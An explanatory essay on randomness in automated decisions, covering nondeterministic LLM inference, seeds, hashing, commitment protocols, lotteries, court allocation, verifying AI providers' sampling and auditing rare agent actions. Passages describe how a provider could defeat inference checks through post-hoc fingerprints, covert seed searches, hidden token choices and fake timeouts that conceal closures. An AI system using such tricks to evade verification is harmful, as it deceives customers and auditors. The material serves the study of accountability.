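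A rerun may reproduce a decision without reproducing the steps that led to it. In Khatchadourian's data-repair task, one model (Claude Sonnet 4) reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, the agent quarantined a faulty record in all three runs but made a call to alert a human only in the first. A log of only the final decisions would not have shown this difference.

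### Why turning off the randomness does not make outputs repeat

Setting a language model's temperature to zero should remove the random draw, since the model then always picks the most probable next token. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues tested whether outputs then repeat, and published the results in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights, which wrote 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

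All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After Horace He and colleagues replaced the arithmetic routines with ones whose results do not depend on how busy the server is, all 1,000 completions were identical throughout.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1004 back to 1000 each time and ends at 1000. If it adds in pairs, it gets 1000 from the first pair and 8 from the second, then rounds their sum, 1008, to 1010.

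He and colleagues attribute differences between repeated runs of ordinary text generation to changes in the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together to save time. They reject a common explanation, the order in which parallel processors happen to finish, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data always gave exactly the same answer. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a routine that splits a sum between two processors when it has one request to handle, but gives each request's whole sum to one processor when it has four. The order in which one person's numbers are added therefore depends on how many other people are using the service. He and colleagues call a routine batch-invariant if its results do not depend on the batch size.

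Such rounding hardly affects the repair agent's own draw. If it moved the estimated value of closing by 0.0001, the agent's decision about whether to close would change for roughly one report every two years. Rounding affects generated text more because each token depends on all the earlier ones. If it changed one token in a thousand, about 39% of 500-token texts would contain at least one change, and everything after that change could differ. A model that reasons at length before scoring a report could then reach different values, and the same random number could lead to a different action.

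*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that reproducing a decision therefore requires both a seed, which makes the deliberate random draw repeatable, and batch-invariant routines, which make the arithmetic repeatable. In the 2025 test, the batch-invariant routines were slower than the usual software. One processor running a smaller model took 26 seconds to handle 1,000 short requests with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after some improvement.

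### What engineers had achieved by late 2026

Gond, Kamath and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) soon confirmed the pattern on another model, Llama-3.1-8B. In *LLM-42*, they ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and almost none matched after it.

They also measured how much the standard remedy slows a server. SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second in its deterministic mode. In a smaller test with 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which had to be repeatable, that mode slowed the whole server from 931 tokens per second to 415. Their own system generates text at full speed, rechecks it in fixed-size blocks and redoes whatever fails the check. It processed 911 tokens per second in the same test, because it rechecked only the request that had to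 be repeatable. This would suit an authority that wants to be able to replay its decisions about tenants but not its drafts of newsletters.

Zhao and colleagues found a larger loss of throughput, up to 74%, on much bigger models, and reduced it by padding every batch to the same size. Throughput with their method was 15% to 324% higher than with batch-invariant routines. They tested it with random sampling on, at a temperature of 0.6 and with a fixed seed. On each of three models, 32 prompts gave the same output alone and in a batch of 32. The outputs were at most eight tokens long, so matching text alone would be weak evidence, since the Feynman completions agreed for 102 tokens without any remedy. But the probabilities of the chosen tokens also matched exactly, which is a much more sensitive test.

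Their guarantee holds only for the same model weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of work among processors. Mahale likewise treats a replay as valid only within one fixed set of hardware and software. An authority that expects complaints three years after a decision would have to keep the old machines or equivalent ones in working order. Software updates can also break reproducibility without anyone noticing. AI systems now write some of the low-level arithmetic routines, and *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) proposes accepting such a routine only if it is batch-invariant.

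Customers of a hosted service have less control. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes sending identical requests with identical seeds to a model run by a third party. None of the four comparable pairs matched, whereas all 34 calls matched on servers that the researchers controlled. Four pairs is a very small sample, and the researchers could not rule out that the service had discarded the seed. Because a service might do this, a housing authority whose contract promises "seeded" decisions should test replay on the live service before relying on it.

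### When the seed changes the conclusion

Reinforcement-learning researchers ran into a related problem years earlier. In their case, the seed affects training, for instance by setting the network's random starting weights, so training with two different seeds can produce two different policies.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed so much that they appeared to come from different distributions under a standard statistical test (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). A reader who saw the curves labelled as two different algorithms would have concluded that one was better.

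There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so one striking split shows that such a mistake can happen, but not how often. The usual practice made the mistake easy to make, though. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every deep reinforcement-learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer. Henderson and colleagues also criticised researchers who ran many trials and reported only the best few.

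Exact replay would not have exposed any of this. In a robotics test, *GzDRL* (2026) found that five training runs with the same seed had coinciding learning curves, while the curves from five runs with different seeds varied widely. A supplier could train the repair agent with ten seeds, show the authority only the best result and hand over everything needed to replay it. The replay would succeed, but the authority would still not know how well the method usually works.

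### What researchers ask people to report

Machine-learning papers now normally report their seeds, but they often don't name the software that runs the model. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, cites a survey by Pape and colleagues of 9,018 papers that ran language models locally. Among those that released no code, only about 36% named the software. This omission matters because the same model weights produced scores up to 16.6 percentage points apart on a mathematics test across five such programs. Verma found that changing only the attention routine within a single program altered the output text for 39% to 55% of prompts.

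Verma advises stating which kind of sameness a task requires (identical text, the same result on the task, or stable averages) and recording the conditions that affect it. Khatchadourian asks researchers to keep every attempt, including failed ones, because otherwise a later success can hide an earlier run. For the repair agent, keeping every attempt would reveal a redraw, which is a repeated draw for the same case after somebody has seen the first result. Mahale wants the record to include the random numbers.

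These are proposals by individual researchers, and the law does not yet require them. The European Union's AI Act will require automatic logs for high-risk systems, but Mahale reports that in July 2026 the Union postponed this requirement from August 2026 to December 2027. Mahale reads it as covering events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system, but not clearly everything needed to reconstruct one decision.

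### Replacing the draw with a person's own data

A designer can also make decisions repeatable by removing the random draw after training. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (2019), studied systems that answer yes or no with some probability. Training under fairness constraints often produces such systems.

The standard conversion always gives the more probable answer, which can change the policy drastically. If a system accepts every applicant with probability 0.51, the converted version accepts everyone, although the original turned away 49%. Converting the repair agent this way would make it always send an engineer.

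Cotter and colleagues analyse an alternative that uses a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any data into a seemingly random number. The system hashes the person's data into a number between 0 and 1 and uses it in place of the random one, so the same data always lead to the same decision. The researchers prove that the overall rates stay close to those of the original randomized system as long as people's data are varied enough. On test data about law students, hashing shifted the performance score the researchers wanted to preserve by 0.001, compared with 0.099 for the standard conversion. On data about criminal defendants, hashing did slightly worse than the standard conversion, with a shift of 0.005 compared with 0.002.

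The condition about varied data matters because any fixed rule must treat identical reports alike. If 100,000 reports are identical, the rule closes either none of them or all of them. To close 1.1%, the authority has to hash something that differs between tenants but has no bearing on their need for heating, such as the flat number. A tenant whose flat number is selected would then have every such report closed, year after year. With a fresh random draw for each report, the chance of a tenant having two in a row closed is about 1 in 7,900.

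The authority could now reproduce each decision perfectly and trace it to a fact about the tenant, but a flat number doesn't justify leaving someone in a cold home any more than a random number does. Using the flat number may be worse, because it can be mistaken for a justification.

People can also exploit the fixed rule. Cotter and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that catches 99% of messages. If the filter draws at random, a spammer sends the same message hundreds of times until one copy gets through. If it hashes the message, the spammer sends hundreds of versions that differ only in their spacing. A tenant whose report was closed could likewise add a full stop, resubmit it and almost certainly get a visit. That does little harm, but a contractor who knew the hash function could reword an invoice until its number fell outside the 10% that the authority inspects, then skimp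 on the job without risking an inspection.

Hashing's weakness is that it treats near-identical cases as unrelated. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) proves that hashing can be almost as unfair as possible between similar people. In the paper's construction, the original system gives everyone a nearly even chance, but the hashed version gives any two people different answers about half the time, however alike they are.

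They show that using one random number for everybody avoids this entirely, because people with similar probabilities then nearly always get the same answer. But the overall rates then depend on a single draw. If the repair agent used one number for a whole year, there would be a 1.1% chance that it closed all 100,000 reports. Wu and colleagues therefore propose a hash that usually gives similar people the same number, and Cotter and colleagues get part of the same benefit by grouping similar cases before hashing. Either way, the designer has to decide which tenants count as similar and justify the boundaries between groups.

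### What a matching replay proves

For a long text, a match is strong evidence that the output came from the stated system. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a checker reran a provider's outputs with the same seed. Over 98% of tokens matched even without batch-invariant routines, and where they differed there were usually only two or three candidates. Because the outputs could vary so little, the checker could tell almost perfectly within 300 tokens whether the provider had substituted a cruder, compressed copy of the model. An auditor therefore doesn't need exact replay for this check.

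A single choice among three actions contains far less information. If the repair agent sent an engineer, 61.5% of all random numbers would reproduce that result. Fewer random numbers produce a closure, but the official who closed the report by hand could still search afterwards for a seed that makes the agent close it too. The search would take about 89 tries on average, which a computer can do in well under a second. The replay would then match perfectly, so the ombudsman also needs proof that somebody fixed the seed before anyone could see its result.

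A genuine seed would establish how the closure came about. The tenant also objects to the 1.1% chance itself, and the replay would not resolve that complaint because it starts from the same values and the same beta, which determine that chance.

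## Proving that a draw was honest

The tenant wants evidence that the authority's own rules produced the closure, and that nobody picked the random number to get it. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, call this property procedural regularity. A decision has it if the decision-maker announced the rules in advance and applied them alike to every case. They break it into four conditions:

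- The same policy produced every decision.
- The decision-maker fixed and reliably recorded the whole policy before knowing whom it would affect.
- Running that policy again on the same inputs reproduces each decision.
- No interested party controls any random input.

Kroll and colleagues trace the idea to American due-process law, which requires general rules instead of rules made for one person. They also stress that a bad policy can meet all four conditions. A housing authority that announced it would close every tenth heating report, and then did so, would meet them. But there is little point in arguing about whether a policy was good until the tenant knows which policy the authority applied.

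### Why publishing the code is not enough

If a system involves no chance, and its code and inputs are public, anyone can check a decision by running the code. Edward Felten, one of Kroll's co-authors, makes this point in a Princeton CITP blog post that is also titled *Accountable Algorithms*. He then asks how a passenger searched "at random" at an airport could tell that the officers really used chance.

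The code can't prove that a draw was honest, because every possible outcome is consistent with it. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100. If an official reports tails, nobody can show that the result is improper, since tails sometimes comes up. The repair agent's published code would likewise be consistent with an engineer, a booked visit or a closure for every tenant.

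A dishonest official can therefore choose the number, or reorder the queue to match reports with numbers already known. The simplest method is a covert redraw, in which the official reruns the program until it gives the answer they want and keeps only the last run. Kroll and colleagues point out that a machine full of numbered balls produces only a few results an hour, while a computer can try thousands or millions in minutes.

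Secret redraws are very hard to detect from the totals. Suppose an official gives 100 friends a second draw whenever the first one doesn't send an engineer. Each friend's chance of getting an engineer rises from 61.5% to 85.2%, which adds about 24 engineer visits a year, but chance alone typically moves the yearly total by about 150. The log wouldn't reveal the redraws either if the official could edit it, and Kroll and colleagues note that people can rewrite logs like any other file.

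Kroll and colleagues cite the case of an employee of the association behind the American "Hot Lotto" lottery, who was convicted of installing software on the computer that controlled the draw and using what it revealed to buy winning tickets. The operator of an honest draw must therefore be unable to predict or control the result.

### Felten's airport checkpoint

The main tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The authority computes a short string from a file and a long random "opening key", then publishes the string. Nobody can work out the file from the string, and the authority cannot later produce a different file that matches it. To open the commitment, the authority releases the file and the key. The key keeps short secrets from being guessed. If the string were computed without it from a number between 1 and 1,000, anyone could compute the string for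 all thousand numbers and see which one matched.

Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* quotes Felten's protocol for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which searches passengers at American airports. It has five steps:

1. **Commit.** Before the checkpoint opens, the TSA picks a secret random number R and publishes a commitment to it. Passengers cannot work out in advance whether officers will search them, and the TSA cannot replace R later.
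2. **Roll dice.** Officials then roll dice in public to get a number D. Because the TSA has already committed to R, it cannot choose an R that cancels out the dice.
3. **Combine.** The TSA adds R and D to get the day's key, K. The same key applies to everybody, so the TSA cannot draw again for one passenger.
4. **Select.** Each passenger gives a name. A fixed function turns the key and the name into "yes" or "no", and an officer announces the answer on the spot. An officer who dislikes somebody's face cannot change it without leaving evidence.
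5. **Open and check.** At the end of the day the TSA opens its commitment. The passenger checks that R matches it, adds D and recomputes the answer. If the answers differ, the TSA cheated, and anyone else can confirm it.

Most passengers would skip the last step, but Felten points out that only a few need to do it. If a random 1% of passengers check and the TSA cheats in 300 passengers' draws, the chance that nobody notices is about 5%.

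The dice roll must have many possible results. If officials rolled only one ordinary die, a corrupt official could try out different values of R before committing and see what each of the six possible keys would mean for a particular friend. With a 5% search rate, almost three quarters of all values of R would result in no search of the friend, whatever the die showed. Finding a value that guaranteed a search of an enemy would take about 64 million tries, which is still easy for a computer. Twenty dice, read as one long number, have about 3.7 quadrillion possible results, which is too many for this kind of planning to work.

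The selection function also has to be public and fixed in advance. A commenter under the Boing Boing post showed why with a mock function that ignored the key and returned "yes" for a list of mostly Muslim and South Asian names. The protocol doesn't stop leaks, because an official who knows the key in the morning can tell a friend whether today is a safe day to fly.

The housing authority could use the same scheme. Each morning it would commit to a secret number and roll dice, then compute each report's random number from the day's key and an identifier for the tenant. Kroll and colleagues recommend an identifier that the decision-maker cannot change, such as a social security number. Otherwise an official who knew the key could assign identifiers that produce favorable draws.

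With an AI system, the authority also has to commit to the model and its settings before anyone knows the key, and to each tenant's message when it arrives. Otherwise the official could leave the random number alone and change the probabilities. Suppose a report's number is 0.985. At beta 5, the agent would book a visit. If the official raises the estimated value of closing from 0.2 to 0.26, the chance of closing rises from 1.13% to 1.52%, the cut-off falls just below 0.985, and the agent closes the report instead.

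### When the inputs must stay private

Opening all these commitments to the public would expose tenants' messages and medical circumstances. The authority could open them only to the ombudsman, but then everyone else would have to trust the ombudsman.

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, avoids this. Kroll and colleagues have the decision-maker publish separate commitments to the policy, the inputs and the outcome. The proof then shows that applying the sealed policy to the sealed inputs gives the sealed outcome. If the commitment to the policy is the same in every case, the public also knows that the decision-maker used one policy throughout, without seeing it.

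Felten applies this to a checkpoint where officers search everyone on a secret list and 5% of other passengers. A passenger who is searched could verify that the search followed the rules without learning whether they were on the list or picked at random. A reader objected that a few flights would reveal which it was, and Felten agreed. Officers would search an ordinary passenger on three flights in a row only once in 8,000 times. Cryptography cannot hide a pattern in the outcomes, so the only remedy is to stop searching people on the list every time.

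The proof also doesn't show whether the inputs were true. The operator of a lottery could add invented entrants and give their winning places to friends, and Kroll and colleagues warn that preventing this requires extra techniques from secure voting. A commitment can't force anyone to open it, either. If the authority claims to have lost the opening key, outsiders know that something went wrong but can't tell what it was. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body should then assume the worst, as American courts may when a party deliberately destroys evidence.

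Somebody also has to supply public randomness that people trust. Dice can be loaded, and an insider can chill some of the balls for a lottery machine and pick out the cold ones. NIST publishes random numbers, but some people distrust them because NIST once standardised a generator in which the US National Security Agency had very likely planted a secret weakness. Even an untampered draw can go wrong, as in 1969, when the American military draft lottery favoured some birth months over others. Kroll and colleagues therefore prefer to mix numbers from several parties who distrust one another. The result is unpredictable if all the parties commit to their numbers before anyone reveals one, and at least one of them chose at random.

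### The visa lottery that did not randomize

Each year the US government offers about 50,000 immigrant visas by lottery to people from countries that send few immigrants. Under the State Department's rules, a computer numbers the entries for each region roughly in order of arrival, reorders them at random and takes the winners from the top of the new list. The department picks about 100,000 winners because roughly half of them never qualify for a visa.

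People could enter the 2012 lottery for thirty days from October 5, 2010. The D.C. federal district court's opinion in *Smirnov v. Clinton* gives the number of entries as over 19 million, while the D.C. Circuit's 2012 appeal judgment gives almost 15 million petitions. A new program was supposed to reorder the entries, but it took them in their original order. As a result, 98% of the winners had applied on the first two days. The other 2% won because, when entries came in too fast, the database left gaps between them and later filled these with entries from further on in the month.

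The department posted the results on May 1, 2011. The next day a user in Ukraine wrote on an immigration message board that all the winners seemed to have applied on October 5 or 6. The department closed the website on May 5, by which time 22,316 people had seen that they had won. It then voided the results and held a new draw in July.

The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) describes the cause. Managers had replaced a commercial statistics package that had worked for years with a program that a single contractor wrote, tested and put into service. The tests checked only whether each region had the right limit and whether the total number of winners was correct, so a program that picked winners alphabetically could have passed.

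Some of the 22,316 people selected in the first draw sued to keep their places. They argued that "random" means haphazard in ordinary English, so an unplanned error had produced a random result. The district court disagreed. It read Congress's requirement of a "strictly" random order to mean a process that gives everyone an equal chance, and most entrants had had no chance at all. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in July 2012. It found the department negligent at most, which was not enough to hold it to the first results, and added that taking visas from the winners of the second draw would be at least as unfair.

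The courts looked for randomness in the process, as Kroll and colleagues do. The results exposed this fault only because it was extreme. If the program had made early entrants only 10% more likely to win, people on the message board would probably not have noticed.

Commitments alone would not have prevented the failure. The department could have committed to the faulty program and then proved that this program chose the winners. But a public seed would have made the fault easy to find, because an auditor who ran the program with two different seeds would have got the same winners twice. Kroll and colleagues propose such a seed for the visa lottery, along with commitments to the software and the entries and a zero-knowledge proof of the result. They add that winners need a proof that strangers can check, because some people suspect winners of having secretly helped the American government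 and may take revenge.

The July draw was also a redraw, since the department had already seen the first results. But it had two safeguards that a covert redraw lacks, because the department announced it and based it on a rule it had published before the first draw.

### New York's school lottery numbers

New York City places about 150,000 children a year in middle and high schools. An algorithm matches families' ranked choices with the schools' priorities, and when a school has too many applicants with equal priority, random numbers assigned to the children determine who gets in. These numbers became much more important in 2021, after the pandemic disrupted tests and grades.

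The city at first refused to show families the numbers. Marian recounts in *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability through Crowdsourcing* that officials called the numbers "truly random" but said parents would not understand such long strings. Parents then filed requests under the state's freedom of information law, and the city gave in. It first emailed the numbers to those who asked, and later showed them on its admissions website before the application deadline.

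Each number has 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. Marian, a computer scientist, recognised the format as a standard one called UUID version 4. Parents pooled their admission results, which showed that the city ranks the numbers from lowest to highest, comparing characters from left to right, so a child whose number starts with 0 is in the best sixteenth. Marian suggested that families would trust the system more if the city named the software function that makes the numbers. New York City Public Schools' *Random Numbers in Admissions* now prints the line of Python code, which calls a function named uuid4, and explains that the function takes no information about the child.

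The code as printed cannot favour children by race or postcode, but a family still cannot verify that the code produced their child's number. The function gets its randomness from the computer's operating system and records no seed, so running it again gives a different number. An employee could generate several numbers for one child and keep the best, or type a good one directly into the database, and the result would look exactly like an honest draw.

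Pooling the numbers would expose only large-scale cheating. Among 60,000 applicants, about 234 should have numbers that start with "00", the best possible start, and chance typically moves that count by about 15. If an employee gave such numbers to 20 friends' children, the count would still look ordinary. Marian shows by simulation that smaller groups vary more. In a group of 600 applicants, a number that starts with "3a" should rank about 23% of the way down the list, but in the simulation it occasionally ranked as high as 18% or as low as 28%. Parents who compare numbers with a few friends can therefore easily mistake a fair lottery for a rigged one.

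The city guards against redraws by families. Applicants for kindergarten and earlier years see their numbers only after the deadline, because a parent who saw the number at once might start new applications until a good one came up. Twins do get an official redraw, because the city gives siblings who apply together the best of their numbers. This raises a twin's chance of a number in the top tenth from 10% to 19%. The rule is published, though it may be unfair to other children.

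One benefit of showing the number early is that a family that writes it down will notice if it changes. To make the draw itself verifiable, the city could compute each pupil's number from their existing student number and a value from a public draw held before applications open. Every family could then recompute its own number and still have it in time to choose schools.

### Poland's allocation of judges

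Poland's Ministry of Justice has used a computer system to assign court cases to judges at random since January 2018. Litigants and governments can both have strong reasons to want a particular judge. The Polish media have described politically sensitive trials in which the system assigned the same person's cases to the same judge several times.

If one person's three trials all go to the same judge, that is a reason to investigate, but it proves little. When each trial is equally likely to go to any of 20 judges, the chance of this is 1 in 400. Among 1,000 people with three trials each, it should happen to two or three. An investigator would need the records of the draws to tell chance from manipulation.

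The ministry would not even explain how the system worked. The Moje Państwo Foundation, a Polish civic organisation, spent four years in litigation with the ministry, as it recounts in *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021). The Supreme Administrative Court ruled that a step-by-step account of how the system picks a judge is public information, however technical it is. The ministry then published a 46-page description in words and diagrams.

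Jan Żankowski, an engineer who reviewed the description for the foundation, thought a programmer could write working code from it. But it left out the inputs, such as the list of judges and their weights, and the source of randomness, so people could still suspect that the ministry ran altered code or that someone repeated a draw until the judge they wanted came up. Żankowski suggested taking the randomness from something public, such as the day's national lottery results or share prices. The description also mentioned a control labelled "Exclude from the draw", with no explanation of who could use it or under what rules.

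In October 2025 the justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, went further. 300Polityka's *Żurek* (2025) reports a recording in which he said, citing unnamed IT specialists, that one person in the ministry had been able to determine who got which case. He added that judges called the system "ziobrolotek", a pun on the national lottery and the name of a former minister, Zbigniew Ziobro. Under the new rules, the system draws only the judge who leads on the case. The head of the court department chooses the other two panel members, following a procedure that the court's president sets. Żurek presented this change mainly as a way to speed up trials, since judges had been rushing between too many panels. The change leaves fewer draws to manipulate, but it doesn't make the remaining draw easier to check.

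The European Union's Court of Justice has since ruled on the system, in response to a Polish court's questions about cases that the system reassigned to a new judge. The Polish court noted in its questions, published on EUR-Lex, that a member of the government had developed the system. EU Law Radar lists a further complaint that nobody could see the source code or verify how the system assigned judges. On October 15, 2026 the Court held that a panel formed this way after a judge asked to be released from the cases still counts as an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026) reports that this holds even if the judge concerned cannot contest the reassignment. The Court also indicated that the system should follow transparent rules that exclude arbitrary use and unauthorised interference. The ruling settles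 the legal standing of such panels but does not show that any particular draw was honest. A litigant would still need the inputs and the seed to check that.

### Whether an AI provider sampled honestly

A company that sells access to a language model is in much the same position as the Polish ministry. It makes the draw on its own computers and tells the customer the result. The customer wants to know that the stated model computed the probabilities and that the company drew from them honestly. Most published methods deal only with the probabilities.

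In one common method, the provider records fingerprints as the model writes. These are some of the model's internal numbers, such as the largest values in its last layer. A checker later runs the same model over the finished text and compares the numbers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that a dishonest provider can write any text it likes, run the model over it afterwards and record fingerprints that match. If an official at the supplier decided to close a tenant's report and typed the answer by hand, fingerprints recorded this way would still match.

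Other methods also require the commitment to come before the random draw, as Felten's checkpoint does. *VeriLLM* (2025) is designed for networks in which strangers' computers run the model. Each computer commits to its intermediate results, and only then does a random function select which of them it must reveal. The computers also cannot tell a test from a real request, so they cannot behave well only during tests. An honest computer has a negligible chance of failing the check, because the check allows for small rounding differences.

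*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) presents proofs for a sample of each model's layers, on models ranging from GPT-2 to one with 70 billion parameters. The more layers a provider changes, the more likely such spot checks are to catch it. If a model has 80 layers and the checker examines 8 at random, a provider that tampers with one layer has a 10% chance of being caught on each answer and a 99.5% chance over 50 answers. A provider that secretly runs a compressed copy changes nearly every layer and would almost certainly fail the first check. Both authors work for TrueOpen, a company that intends to use the protocol in its own network. They have published their logs but not their modified software, so outsiders cannot yet fully repeat the experiments.

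Only a check that includes the random numbers can test the draw itself. One such check is the same-seed replay that Karvonen and colleagues used to detect compressed models. They tested it on ordinary sampling from a single model, but not on speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large one accepts or rejects them. They mention that providers may also add constrained decoding, which forces the output into a fixed format. The repair agent might well use constrained decoding, since its answer has to be one of three actions.

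A dishonest provider could hide manipulation among the small mismatches that an honest provider cannot avoid. About 2% of tokens differed in the replays, or ten in a text of 500. If a provider could choose freely between two candidates at ten places, it could pick from 1,024 versions of the text without exceeding the normal number of mismatches. Batch-invariant routines would remove this opportunity.

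Covert redraws are a bigger problem. A provider that chooses the seed can search for one that gives the answer it wants, just as the official could after closing a report by hand, and every token will still replay correctly. A customer who chooses the seed and can run the model can do the same. Felten's approach would solve this. The provider commits to the model and a secret number, the customer sends a random number with the request, and the two numbers together determine the seed.

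Even then, the provider sees the answer first, so it can report an error and ask the customer to try again. If the repair agent's supplier wanted its product to look safer than it is, it could report a timeout whenever the first draw was a closure, then draw again with a new seed. The record would show about 13 closures a year instead of 1,127, along with an unremarkable 1.1% error rate. To prevent this, a retry has to use the same seed and inputs as the failed request, and the failure has to stay in the log.

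No deployed AI service yet proves to its customers that an answer was the first and only draw from the stated model, made with a seed that neither side could choose. Karvonen and colleagues were still urging providers to adopt the standard software and sampling methods that outside checkers would need. TrueOpen's network is still in development.

The housing authority can protect the last step without waiting for them. It can ask the provider's model only for the three estimated values and make the draw on its own computer, using a seed from public dice. The tenant could then check the draw with very simple software, but would still have to trust the provider for the values.

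## Auditing a system through its probabilities

An honest draw can still come from a bad policy. To judge the policy, an auditor has to estimate how likely the repair agent is to take each action on a given kind of report, and a single output is weak evidence of those probabilities. For the broken-heating report, the agent sends an engineer 61.5% of the time at beta 5 and 88.1% at beta 20. If the auditor submits that report once and the agent sends an engineer, the result favours beta 20 over beta 5 by only about 1.4 to 1.

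A closure would be stronger evidence, because it is over 100,000 times as likely at beta 5 as at beta 20. It would more or less refute a supplier's claim that beta was 20. But one closure would hardly help the auditor distinguish a closure rate of 1% from one of 5%, and the auditor would be unlikely to see even one.

### How many runs a rare action takes

If an action has probability p, one run misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p) to the power n. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of seeing the action at least once sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for n:

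n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Action | Probability | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Booked visit at beta 20 | 11.9% | 24 |
| Closure at beta 5 | 1.13% | 265 |
| One in 1,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in 100,000 | 0.001% | about 300,000 |
| Closure at beta 20 | about 1 in 10 million | about 30 million |

For a rare action with probability p, an auditor needs about 3 ÷ p runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If 265 runs produce no closure, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1.1%, which still allows more than 1,100 closures a year. Estimating the rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes far more runs, about 10,700.

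Sampling doesn't work for very rare actions. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when an action's probability is far below 1/n, it almost never appears in n samples, so sampling can't distinguish a probability of one in ten billion from one ten billion times smaller.

An auditor with access to the system's internals can read the probability instead of waiting for the action. The repair agent computes its 1.13% before every draw, so one query reveals it. But if a language model produces the three values by reasoning, they may differ between runs. Suppose it assigns closing a value of 0.2 in half the runs and 0.4 in the other half, so the chance of closure is 1.13% or 3.01%. Averaging the computed probabilities over 85 runs gives the overall rate to within 0.2 points, while counting closures would take about 19,400 runs for the same precision.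 *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the highest probabilities across a set of test queries to forecast behaviour too rare for the test to show directly.

### Comparing two groups

An audit for discrimination has to estimate two rates and the gap between them. Suppose the repair agent values closing at 0.26 instead of 0.2 when a tenant writes in imperfect English. Those tenants then face a closure rate of 1.52% instead of 1.13%, or about 390 extra closures per 100,000 reports. With the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of runs for each group is roughly

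7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two closure rates. That comes to about 13,600 runs per group, or 27,000 in all. If the second group's rate were double the first's, 2,050 runs per group would do.

Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. Checking several groups also adds runs, because ten independent comparisons at the 5% threshold have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Dividing the threshold by ten fixes this but requires about 70% more runs for each comparison.

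Auditors often try a simpler test. They submit the same case twice, changing only the person's name, and count how often the decision changes. This test is badly misleading when the policy is stochastic. At beta 5, two identical reports get different actions 48% of the time, so if an auditor changed the name on 1,000 reports and got a different decision on 482 of them, that would not be evidence of discrimination.

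The auditor therefore needs to know how often the system's decisions differ on identical inputs. *Instability Floors* (2026) uses ten identical repeats to measure this rate for a clinical AI agent. The rate varied eightfold between medical actions, so one overall figure is not enough. The repair agent's rate is 47% when deciding whether to send an engineer and 2% when deciding whether to close the report.

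Counting changed decisions can also hide a large effect. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) tests how an extra fact about one of two people, such as being a caregiver, shifts a model's choice between them in medical allocation, with 20 runs per condition. The caregiver fact moved DeepSeek V4 Flash's probabilities more than any other tested model's, but flipped its majority choice in only 19% of cases, against 81% for GPT-5-mini. The shift in probability was a steadier measure than the number of flips, because DeepSeek's model had often started so far from even odds that a large shift left its majority choice unchanged.

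### Asking language models the same question again

Researchers have repeated many kinds of decision in this way, and the rates of inconsistency they report range from 3% to over 50%, partly because they count different things. Some report the share of questions on which at least one run disagreed with the others, which rises with the number of runs. Others report how often a single run departs from the model's usual answer. If a model departed from its usual answer 3% of the time on every question, 20 runs would include a disagreement on 46% of the questions.

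The highest rates of inconsistent answers come from law. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) used 500 US federal appeals cases on which the judges had disagreed. They had a model summarise each case with the names changed, then asked other models 20 times per case which side should win. Even at temperature zero, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave both answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, which runs only at temperature 1.0, gave both on 14 of the 50 questions it received.

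These were deliberately hard cases and the models are now old, but the result about their reasoning is more lasting. A legal expert compared contradictory answers that the same model had given to the same question and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how much weight they gave each argument, so someone who read just one would have had nothing to object to.

Recent medical tests show more stability. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), three frontier models chose between two courses of action ten times per case, at temperature 1.0. About 3% of runs departed from the majority choice, and rewording the case produced no statistically detectable increase. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports three runs of 13 models on up to 1,273 questions. The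 share of questions a model answered the same way every time ranged from 92.3% for Solar Decide to 100% for four models.

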